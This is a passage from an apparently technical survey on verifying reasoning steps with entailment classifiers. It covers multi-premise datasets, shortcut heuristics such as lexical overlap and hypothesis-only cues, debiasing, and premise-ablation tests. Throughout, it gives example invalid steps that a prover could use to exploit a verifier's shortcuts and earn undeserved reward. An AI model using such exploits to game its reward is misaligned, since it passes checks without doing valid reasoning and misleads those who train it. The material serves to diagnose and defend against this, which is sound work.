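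A better version finds the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score separately, then subtracts the second from the first. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use this method to check generated text against a source document. Their DeBERTa classifier compares each claim with up to 31 passages, ranging in length from a sixteenth of the document to all of it. If a claim depends on two sentences that are far apart, at least one passage therefore contains both.

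The same design would suit a reasoning step. The classifier would score each premise alone, then all of them together. In the soil example, the premise about roots would probably contradict "Planting trees increases soil erosion" strongly enough to cancel the misleading 0.60. But subtraction has no effect when the misleading premise is irrelevant and no other premise contradicts the conclusion.

### Multiple Premise Entailment

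Researchers have long known that separate judgments about each premise can't simply be combined into a judgment about all of them together. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) introduced a dataset of 10,000 items to study the problem. The premises in each item are four captions that different people wrote for the same photograph. The hypothesis is a simplified version of either the fifth caption for that photograph or a caption for an unrelated photograph. Five crowdworkers judged whether the hypothesis could describe the same scene as the premises.

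Lai and colleagues also tried to remove easy answers by excluding hypotheses that anyone could get by simplifying one premise, and by requiring that at most half of the hypothesis's content words occur in the premises. Average word overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.44 in SNLI.

The 1,000 development items also have labels for each caption alone. None of the four single-caption labels matched the label for the full set in 21.8 percent of items, and all four matched in only 9.8 percent. In one item where none matched, the hypothesis was about a team waiting, and the four captions described football players. Each caption alone left the hypothesis open, even one about a defensive player waiting for the snap, but together they supported it.

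A majority vote over these human labels gave the right answer for 34.6 percent of the items. Comparing the number of entailment labels with the number of contradiction labels raised this to 41.7 percent. Always answering "contradiction" would have done about as well, since that label made up 41.6 percent of the training data. So even perfect single-premise judgments would help little if combined by simple voting.

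The baselines were small neural networks that are now obsolete, but comparing them is still useful because some read the captions as one text and another scored each caption separately.

| Model | How it handles the premises | Trained on SNLI | Trained on the new data | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Joins them | 52.6 | 53.5 | 60.4 |
| LSTM with attention | Joins them | 55.0 | 53.9 | 64.0 |
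| Sum of experts | Scores each one, then adds the scores | 55.9 | 56.3 | 60.0 |

Scoring the premises separately worked slightly better when the models had only one kind of training data. Joining the premises worked better after training on SNLI and then on the new data, but only for the network with attention, which can match words in the hypothesis to words anywhere in the premises.

For a verifier, the errors on neutral items are more worrying than the averages. The plain LSTM trained on SNLI correctly classified 85.8 percent of entailments but only 8.4 percent of neutral items. Training on both datasets raised accuracy on neutral items to 40.9 percent. People also found the neutral label hard, and on average only 42 percent of annotators agreed with it.

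The dataset isn't a close match for deductive steps, where a missing premise usually makes the inference invalid. Its four captions give overlapping accounts of one scene, so a reader gathers evidence from them and can often do without one caption.

### Joint checking with newer models

As a baseline for ARES, You et al. (2025) tested something closer to a step verifier, which judged each claim against all the earlier ones together. With GPT-4o-mini, this gave a macro-F1 of 59.6 on PRMBench and 69.9 on DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning chains. Four methods that compare statements in pairs scored 46.5 to 57.0 on PRMBench and 41.6 to 57.1 on DeltaBench.

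They also used the scores to choose between a correct chain and a corrupted copy. Averaging the step scores picked the correct chain 79 percent of the time with joint checking and 48 to 63 percent with the pairwise methods.

One of their synthetic proofs shows why checking claims in pairs is not enough. The proof starts from a fact and a list of rules such as "VD → H3", which means that H3 follows from VD. Checking a step that derives H3 requires both the rule and the earlier claim that VD holds. Two of the pairwise methods gave this valid step a score of 0. The other two gave a score of 1 to a later step that used a rule missing from the list. The joint check judged both steps correctly.

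Joint checking wasn't always better. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it kept its lead on PRMBench but scored 50.6 on DeltaBench, compared with 52.8 for the best pairwise method. It also did slightly worse than the best pairwise method on the synthetic proofs as a whole, where the earlier claims often included mistakes. Showing a model all the premises helps only if the model can use them and they are the right ones.

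### Steps written by language models: RDTE

The largest gains from training on multi-premise steps come from RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), a dataset of labels that Weir and colleagues collected with their rubric. To write each step, called a decomposition, ChatGPT or GPT-4 started with a hypothesis and proposed two or three premises that would prove it. The dataset has 267 decompositions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and 775 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

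Four of the paper's authors did the labeling, with two people scoring each decomposition from 1 to 5 on these criteria:

- **Relevance:** whether a premise, considered alone, makes a difference to the conclusion.
- **Redundancy:** whether it still makes a difference once the other premises are present.
- **Factuality:** whether the premise is true. They scored this only for ARC, because few readers know facts such as an actor's birth year.
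- **Sufficiency:** whether the premises together are enough to make the conclusion reasonable to believe.

Several rules cap the sufficiency score based on the other criteria. For example, sufficiency can be at most 3 if a premise scores 2 or less for relevance or factuality, or if only one premise remains after the annotator ignores the irrelevant and redundant ones. Only a score of 4 or 5 passes, so a conclusion that a single premise proves by itself fails, although the maximum rule would give it a high score.

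The separate scores help explain why only 27 percent of the decompositions passed. Irrelevant premises appeared in 49 percent of them and redundant premises in 36 percent, and 28 percent of the decompositions checked for factuality had a false premise. A prover can also exploit redundant premises. Many of the failures were real failures of inference.

In one case, the hypothesis was that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises were that the canyon's landscape has become wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't connect erosion to the widening, and the decomposition got a 2 for sufficiency. A verifier that checked only whether each premise was true and on topic would have passed it.

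The detailed instructions made the labels more consistent than earlier ones. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 for the *Entailer* labels and 0.31 for a larger collection of steps written by GPT-3. Even so, two careful readers disagreed fairly often.

### Training data and model size

Weir and colleagues tested verifiers on RDTE using $F_{0.5}$. This metric combines precision $p$, the share of accepted steps that are valid, with recall $r$, the share of valid steps that the verifier accepts:

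$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,p\,r}{0.25\,p+r}.$$

The table gives $F_{0.5}$, with precision and recall in brackets. $F_{0.5}$ gives more weight to precision than to recall, which makes sense for a reward because low precision means many false accepts. With a 27 percent pass rate, a verifier that accepted everything would score about 32.

| Verifier | ARC | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on older multi-premise data | 37 (33, 76) | 36 (32, 95) |
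| Off-the-shelf NLI model | 45 (42, 68) | 44 (39, 85) |
| Entailer-11B | 48 (45, 68) | 38 (33, 90) |
| GPT-4 with the rubric and examples | 59 (55, 90) | 53 (49, 74) |
| The same RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's labels | 66 (68, 57) | 56 (56, 56) |

The first and last rows are the most informative because they describe the same small network with different training data. Changing the data raised its score by 29 points on ARC and 20 on HotpotQA. Increasing the model's size helped much less. Entailer-11B has 11 billion parameters and was trained on mostly the same older data as the first RoBERTa, which it beat by 11 points on ARC and only 2 on HotpotQA.

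Training on examples with several premises was not enough by itself. The older data came from EntailmentBank, *Entailer* and the science question set QASC, which all combine facts, but the RoBERTa model trained on it still did worse than the off-the-shelf NLI model and accepted nearly everything on HotpotQA. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) lists more data of this kind, including e-SNLI, which adds a written explanation to each SNLI premise. But a model could learn to ignore one of the two texts, since the original premise in an entailed SNLI pair is already enough to support the hypothesis. The invalid examples and the standard used for labeling seem to matter more than the number of premises.

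The distilled RoBERTa was more precise than GPT-4 but rejected over 40 percent of the valid steps. On ordinary F1, which weights precision and recall equally, GPT-4 would score higher, by about 68 to 62 on ARC and 59 to 56 on HotpotQA. The test also favors RoBERTa because its training data came from the same search system as the test data and followed the same rubric. Current language models would probably do much better than the GPT-4 of that time, both as verifiers and as sources of labels.

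Sanyal and colleagues also found that training data can make up for a model's smaller size. Their benchmark combines ten datasets, most of which have premises of several sentences. An NLI-trained RoBERTa did very well on two of the NLI datasets but averaged only 0.63 macro-F1 on a sample from all ten, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. Training Flan-T5-xxl, an open model, on a mixture of task types raised its average on the full benchmark from 0.71 to 0.78, close to GPT-4's 0.79.

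Weir and colleagues also put classifiers trained on the new labels into a system that searches for entailment trees, replacing both an older RoBERTa filter and ordinary ChatGPT. Accuracy rose from 72.8 to 79.2 percent on science questions with a clean set of facts, and from 46.1 to 51.3 percent on HotpotQA.

The improvement did not carry over to BaRDa, the dataset that separates validity from truth. The distilled RoBERTa scored 72 on it, the same as before its new training, while the off-the-shelf NLI model scored 79. The distilled model accepted only 47 percent of BaRDa's valid steps, probably because RDTE's rubric is much stricter than the instructions used to label BaRDa. On the ARC part of RDTE, about a third of the steps the distilled model accepted were invalid, so a prover trained against it would have many false accepts to learn from.

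## Finding which shortcuts the classifier relies on

A shortcut is a surface feature, such as shared words, that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a step valid. The false accepts it causes follow a pattern that a prover can learn, which makes them more dangerous than false accepts that have nothing in common. Researchers have documented several shortcuts in classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and most are easy to test for.

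### Conclusions built from the premises' words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns give the accuracy of BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, after training on MultiNLI.

| Shortcut | What the classifier assumes | A pair it gets wrong | Entailed pairs (%) | Non-entailed pairs (%) |
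|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98 | 16 |

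HANS has ten templates for each of three shortcuts. The hypothesis follows from the premise in pairs from five of these templates, but not in pairs from the other five. Each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000 pairs. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly do what the sentence describes, which prevents a classifier from succeeding by rejecting odd hypotheses such as "The book read the student".

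Guessing would score 50 percent on HANS. BERT got 84 percent on MultiNLI's test set, but it accepted at least 84 percent of the invalid HANS pairs in every group. Crowdworkers averaged only 76 percent on HANS, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so their mistakes don't seem to come from these shortcuts.

The training data explains much of BERT's behavior. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can get those 133 right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

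The same habit appears in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the neutral and contradictory ones. Since the labels are balanced, such a hypothesis was an entailment about 96 percent of the time. Deleting a few words from the premise is a quick way for a worker to write a true sentence.

In a proof, the constituent shortcut is probably the most harmful of the three, because so many premises are conditional. Take the premises "If the roots die, the soil erodes" and "Roots hold soil in place". A classifier that accepts any clause it finds in the premises would pass the conclusion "The soil erodes", although the premises don't establish that the roots have died. BERT's accuracy was 0 percent when the hypothesis was the main clause of a sentence with "if" or "unless", as it is here, and about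 50 percent when it was the clause after "if" or "unless". A verifier with this weakness would let a prover use a rule without showing that its condition holds.

### Full overlap and low overlap

Later work suggests that more overlap does not always mean a higher score. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained classifiers on MultiNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, grouped by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these groups.

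| Lexical overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80 percent to just under full | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40 to 60 percent | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above zero, under 20 percent | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The classifiers strongly favor entailment only at full overlap, and a single new word is often enough to remove that preference. At low overlap, they lean toward rejection, and BERT rejected over 40 percent of the entailed pairs.

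Both errors matter for the soil example, where the invalid conclusion overlaps fully with its premises and the valid one does not. A classifier like BERT might well reject a valid rewording such as "Reforesting hillsides keeps earth in place", which has almost no overlap. Using such a classifier as a reward would discourage a prover from paraphrasing.

Joining several premises probably makes the problem worse, because a longer text is more likely to contain every word in the conclusion. A prover could cite an extra premise just because it contains the one word in the conclusion that the other premises lack.

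### What larger models and longer training change

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested how much reliance on lexical overlap depends on ordinary training choices. They trained each model on MultiNLI with six combinations of random seed and learning rate, and took the median result. "Early" means one pass through the training data and "late" means six. The middle columns cover only the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

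| Model | Stage | Entailed (%) | Non-entailed (%) | Gap | MultiNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Early | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| BERT-base | Late | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 84.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | Early | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 85.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Late | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Early | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Late | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 | 89.3 |

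The improvement for RoBERTa is large, but it barely shows in MultiNLI accuracy. The two RoBERTa-base models differ by only 1.2 points on that measure, yet one accepts 90 percent of the invalid overlap pairs and the other accepts 23 percent.

For BERT-base, however, nearly half of the fall in the gap came from rejecting more valid pairs, and average accuracy on the two groups rose only from about 50 to 53 percent. The gap alone is therefore a poor measure for a verifier, and it is better to report false accepts and false rejections separately.

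It is unclear how much of this carries over to other shortcuts. Rajaee and colleagues also trained models for 20 passes over the data instead of three. Accuracy on all the non-entailed pairs in HANS rose from 29.3 to 32.6 percent for BERT and stayed at 48.2 percent for RoBERTa. They used base-size models and included the subsequence and constituent pairs, whose shortcuts may be harder to unlearn. On a paraphrase test with high word overlap, Bandel and colleagues' best model correctly classified only 42 percent of the pairs that weren't paraphrases.

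The shortcuts a classifier relies on can also depend on the random seed used in training. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers that, for each task, had the same pretrained BERT and the same training data. Only the seed differed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. The classifiers trained on MultiNLI still fell into two clusters. Those in one cluster ignored word order and relied on shared words, while those in the other were sensitive to syntax and tended toward the constituent shortcut. Further training moved some paraphrase models near the boundary into the better cluster, but models well inside a cluster stayed there. A published HANS result for "BERT" or "RoBERTa" is therefore not enough, and the test has to be run on the exact classifier that will supply the reward.

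Current language models are far larger than any of these and would probably do well on HANS. But when people want a verifier that takes little compute, they often use a classifier no bigger than RoBERTa-large, and even the best version of RoBERTa-large here accepts 7.6 percent of invalid overlap pairs.

There is also some evidence that shared words still influence much larger models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to produce embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. Each test item has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. With $d$ for the distance between two embeddings, a model succeeds on an item if

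$$d(\text{original}, \text{paraphrase}) < \min\{d(\text{original}, \text{distractor}),\ d(\text{paraphrase}, \text{distractor})\}.$$

Rizwan and colleagues ran this test at every layer. Errors became less common in the later layers but never disappeared, and success often dipped around the middle of the network. The specialized embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, but they struggled when it changed an attribute, such as color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The subject-object swaps in HANS change the same kind of relation.

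This experiment measures distances between embeddings rather than entailment verdicts, so a model could fail it and still judge steps correctly. It is more directly relevant to a verifier that uses embeddings to pick premises or detect repeated conclusions.

### Cues in the conclusion alone

A classifier can also get the label right without using the premises. Any feature of the conclusion that makes this possible is a hypothesis-only cue. Researchers usually look for such cues in a dataset by training a second classifier on the hypotheses alone and comparing its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label.

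Poliak and colleagues did this for ten datasets, and on six of them their model beat always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues got similar results with a simpler classifier that counts words and word pairs. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) later reported higher accuracy on MultiNLI using RoBERTa. MultiNLI has two evaluation sets, one with the same genres as the training data ("matched") and one with new genres ("mismatched").

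| Accuracy without the premise (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Word counts (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa (*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*) | – | – | 60.4 |

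To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label goes with a given word:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{word}, \text{label})}{\text{count}(\text{word})}.$$

In SNLI, every example containing "Nobody" was labeled contradiction, as were 88 percent of those containing "sleeping". The label was neutral for 93 percent of examples with "tall" and 83 percent of those with "because". It was entailment for 90 percent of examples with "instrument" and the same share of those with "least".

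These words come from the way workers wrote the sentences. To write a sentence that is definitely true, a worker can replace "dog" with "animal" or "three" with "at least two". For one that might be true, the worker can easily add a reason or an adjective the caption doesn't mention. For a false one, the worker can negate the caption or say that everyone in the photo is asleep.

The instructions probably made this worse. The words "animal" and "outdoors" echo the sample entailment about dogs in a field, and they became signs of entailment. Clauses giving a purpose, like "to catch a stick", became a sign of neutral. Length is another cue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words, while 60 percent of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

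Full NLI models depend on these cues to some extent. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, the scores were 87.6 and 64.1 percent. Hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, so these differences may overstate how much the cues help. Testing whether a particular verifier ignores its premises requires removing the premises and scoring the steps again.

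A prover could exploit these cues by concluding "Some animals live outdoors" from the two premises about trees and soil. The sentence is short, general and true, but the premises have nothing to do with animals. The classifier could also give a valid conclusion a low score just because it contains "no" or "never".

Two of the other datasets that Poliak and colleagues studied show the risks of generating invalid steps automatically. In one, a program had created many of the non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word, which often made them ungrammatical. Their model apparently learned to use bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment. In samples of 50, 88 percent of the hypotheses it correctly labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it correctly labeled non-entailed.

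In the other, world knowledge was often enough to determine the label, as in "Experts were sentient", and accuracy without the premise reached 86.6 percent. Similarly, if most of the invalid science steps in the training data have false conclusions, the classifier could learn to judge a step by whether its conclusion is true, which is the weakness BaRDa exposed in GPT-4.

### Training data written by language models

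Language models now write a good deal of training data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that the models' writing was less varied than crowdworkers'. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training premises. Each model produced about 134,000 training pairs.

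A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 86 to 96 percent on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72 percent on the matching part of SNLI. A simple classifier using only ten words passed 60 percent on each machine-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The models that wrote the data often reused the same wording with the same label. In GPT-4's data, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times, nearly always as a contradiction. In Mistral's data, the capitalized word "There" appeared with the entailment label 99 percent of the time.

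Checking the labels would not have revealed these shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than the 92.7 percent for SNLI. The models' hypotheses were also similar enough that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did well on another's.

The problem comes partly from asking for a sentence to fit a label, and asking a model for "an invalid step" is the same kind of request. Newer models may reduce the problem by writing with more variety than these old ones. The data that Weir and colleagues used for their RoBERTa verifier should also have less of it, because a model wrote the steps first and GPT-4 labeled them afterward. With either method, it is worth training a hypothesis-only classifier on the conclusions before training the verifier, since this takes little time.

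If a verifier had learned patterns in GPT-4's output, a prover could probably get a good score by writing "There are individuals in the environment" after almost any premises.

### Common and uncommon verbs

Verb frequency is a subtler cue. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared verb frequencies in four datasets. On average, the hypothesis's verbs were more common than the premise's when the label was entailment and less common when it was not. The differences in MultiNLI were only about 5 percent in either direction, but in Levy/Holt, where each sentence has one verb, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were over twice as common as those in their premises.

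The pattern makes sense because specific words entail general ones, as "whisper" entails "talk", and general words tend to be more common. In WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, the general verb in such a pair was on average about three times as common as the specific one. A preference for common verbs is therefore often right, but it fails when the common verb isn't a generalization of the rarer one.

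Cheng and colleagues divided Levy/Holt into pairs that follow the frequency pattern and pairs that go against it. They tested language models before and after tuning them on an entailment dataset. They scored the models by area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates entailed from non-entailed pairs across all thresholds.

| Model | Tuned? | Follows the pattern | Goes against it | Drop |
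|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | No | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Yes | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 65.3 | 57.2 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 83.6 | 58.8 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | No | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Yes | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |

Tuning improved the two smaller models by 11 and 18 points where the pattern held, but by less than 2 points where it didn't. Looking only at the average, one would conclude that they had become much better at inference. The 70B model changed little, which is consistent with larger models relying less on the shortcut, although it had a drop of 13.7 points before tuning. The split could also separate easy inferences from hard ones, but that wouldn't explain why the drop grew so much after tuning.

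A step that exploits the cue might conclude "Roots make minerals" from "Roots absorb water" and "Water in soil carries minerals". "Make" is a much more common verb than "absorb" or "carry", but it changes the meaning. The cue also works against some valid steps. For example, "Everyone in the room is whispering" follows from "Everyone in the room is talking" and "Anyone who talks in the room whispers", but "whisper" is a rarer verb than "talk".

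### Training a classifier to ignore a known shortcut

The standard response to these shortcuts is debiasing, which changes the training so that a known shortcut no longer helps the classifier. The best-known method is product-of-experts training. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed it for NLI at about the same time. Unlike adding challenge examples to the training data, it requires no new labels.

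The method starts with a bias model, which sees only the shortcut, for example the amount of overlap or the conclusion without its premises. The main classifier then trains together with this frozen model. If $p$ is the main classifier's distribution over the labels and $b$ is the bias model's, training uses the combined distribution

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b),$$

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to 1. After training, the bias model is thrown away and the main classifier works alone.

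Suppose that 9 of every 10 training steps with full overlap are valid. A bias model that uses only overlap then gives each of these steps a 0.9 probability of being valid. The main classifier starts at 0.5, so the combined probability is 0.9. Each training example pushes the classifier toward the correct label by an amount equal to 1 minus that label's current probability.

| Ten steps with full overlap | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
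|---|---|---|
| Push toward "valid" from 9 valid steps | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Push toward "invalid" from 1 invalid step | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

Ordinary training teaches the classifier that full overlap means a valid step. With the bias model included, the effects of the nine valid steps and the one invalid step cancel, so the classifier can only improve by finding something else that distinguishes the invalid step. He et al. show that an example contributes nothing to the main classifier's training if the bias model already gets it right with certainty, and has its ordinary effect if the bias model gives every label equal probability.

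The formula assumes that, given the label, the shortcut is independent of the rest of the example. When this assumption fails, the main classifier can overcorrect. In an artificial test by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, the classifier could detect when the bias model was unreliable, and it learned to give the label favored by the bias an average probability of 22.5 percent, when an unbiased model would have given it 33 percent. To correct this, they let the classifier learn how much weight to give $\log b$ on each example.

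On HANS, the method improves soundness but considerably reduces completeness. When Rajaee and colleagues applied it to BERT, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 29.3 to 62.2 percent, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.5 to 71.6. Overall accuracy rose by only 3 points, so much of the effect was that BERT accepted fewer pairs with high overlap, whether or not they were entailed. A higher threshold might have achieved some of that. The method also did not improve accuracy on entailed pairs with low overlap.

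A later variant in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) did better. It raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 52.4 to 83.7 percent for overlap, from 10.0 to 26.4 percent for subsequence, and from 17.8 to 45.2 percent for constituent, while accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 88 percent. But a verifier that still accepts 74 percent of invalid subsequence pairs would be easy to exploit.

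The most recent test, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), is less informative than its title suggests. It trained ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter network, on SNLI. Unlike the formula above, its method gives an example less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is about it. SNLI accuracy fell only from 89.3 to 89.1 percent, while the share of examples on which the classifier agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45.0 percent.

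It is unclear how much debiasing reduced the classifier's reliance on cues. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly when that model was right, so some agreement is harmless. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7 percent in one place and 45.8 percent in another. If 45.8 percent is correct, the debiased classifier agrees with that model about as often as a perfect one would. If 57.7 percent is correct, even the original classifier agreed less often than a perfect one would, so the further drop after debiasing isn't clearly an improvement.

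On 150 test examples with both a negation and high overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9 to 82.7 percent, a difference of about six examples. Mathew reports that both classifiers still had trouble with numerical reasoning and complex uses of negation.

Debiasing is still worth trying when a diagnostic has found a specific shortcut, as long as someone measures how many valid steps the debiased classifier rejects. Its main limitation when the classifier is used as a reward is that the person training the verifier usually has to know the shortcut in advance, or at least guess what a weak model would learn, while the prover can find shortcuts that nobody has identified.

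### Shortcuts, diagnostics and example steps

Every step in the table is invalid except the low-overlap step, which is valid but which the classifier is likely to reject. "The soil premises" are the two about tree roots and planting trees.

| Shortcut | Diagnostic | Example step |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Rearrange the premises' words into a conclusion that doesn't follow | Roots hold soil + Soil holds water → Water holds roots |
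| Subsequence | Use an unbroken run of words that crosses a phrase boundary | The soil near the trees eroded + Heavy rain fell → The trees eroded |
| Constituent | Take a clause out of an "if", "unless" or "or" sentence | If the roots die, the soil erodes + Roots hold soil in place → The soil erodes |
| Low overlap treated as invalid | Reword valid conclusions and see whether their scores fall | The soil premises → Reforesting hillsides keeps earth in place |
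| Wording of the conclusion | Train a classifier on the conclusions alone and list the words that predict each label | The soil premises → Some animals live outdoors |
| Habits of the model that wrote the data | Do the same for the machine-written conclusions, and count repeated phrases | The soil premises → There are individuals in the environment |
| Verb frequency | Compare accuracy on steps that move toward common verbs and steps that move toward rare ones | Roots absorb water + Water in soil carries minerals → Roots make minerals |

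## Testing whether the verifier reads the premises

Premise ablation means removing or replacing a step's premises to see whether the verifier's score changes. Unlike the diagnostics for particular shortcuts, it doesn't require guessing which words the classifier has learned to rely on. It also matters for training, because if the verifier gives a conclusion a high score regardless of its premises, the prover isn't rewarded for deriving the conclusion from them.

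### Four ways to change the premises

The tester keeps the conclusion fixed, scores the original step, and then scores it again after each of these changes:

- Remove all the premises.
- Remove one premise at a time.
- Replace the premises with those of another step.
- Reverse one premise, so that "Tree roots reduce soil erosion" becomes "Tree roots increase soil erosion".

An empty premise is unlike anything in NLI training data, so a low score may only be a reaction to unusual input. De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (*Math Natural Language Inference*, 2025) avoided this by replacing the premise with an unrelated true sentence.

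Premises from another step usually share few words with the conclusion, so a classifier that relies on lexical overlap would reject them for the wrong reason. Replacements with similar vocabulary are better. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, did this for fact-checking by using BM25 to find evidence written for other claims on related topics.

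Reversing a premise's meaning leaves nearly all its words in place, so word overlap can't explain much of a change in score. An antonym works better than "not", since classifiers trained on MultiNLI may associate any added negation with non-entailment. A language model can write the reversals, but someone still has to check that they worked. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) includes a prompt for generating the smallest edit to a premise that changes the label while the hypothesis stays the same.

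### Two measures for five steps

Write $s(P_i, c_i)$ for the verifier's score on step $i$, with premises $P_i$ and conclusion $c_i$, and $s(\varnothing, c_i)$ for its score without premises. The drop is

$$D_i = s(P_i, c_i) - s(\varnothing, c_i),$$

which the tester averages over all steps. The retained share is the proportion of accepted steps that the verifier still accepts without their premises. With acceptance threshold $t$,

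$$R = \frac{\#\{i : s(P_i,c_i)\ge t \text{ and } s(\varnothing,c_i)\ge t\}}{\#\{i : s(P_i,c_i)\ge t\}}.$$

The change in score and any change in the pass/fail verdict are both worth reporting, because a step whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.51 still passes at a threshold of 0.5.

Here are five steps:

1. Tree roots reduce soil erosion + Planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment → Planting trees decreases soil erosion
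2. Metals conduct electricity + Copper is a metal → Copper conducts electricity
3. Armor is made of metal + Metal conducts heat → Armor conducts electricity
4. A magnet can pick up wooden objects + A pencil is made of wood → A magnet can pick up pencils
5. Every glim is a dorv + Every dorv floats → Every glim floats

Step 3 is invalid and the others are valid. All the scores in the table are invented.

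| Step | All premises | None | Without the first | Without the second | Another step's premises | First premise reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Soil | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 2. Copper | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 3. Armor | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 4. Pencils | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
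| 5. Glims | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The average drop is 1.70 / 5 = 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts all five steps when given the premises and three of them without, so the retained share is 60 percent.

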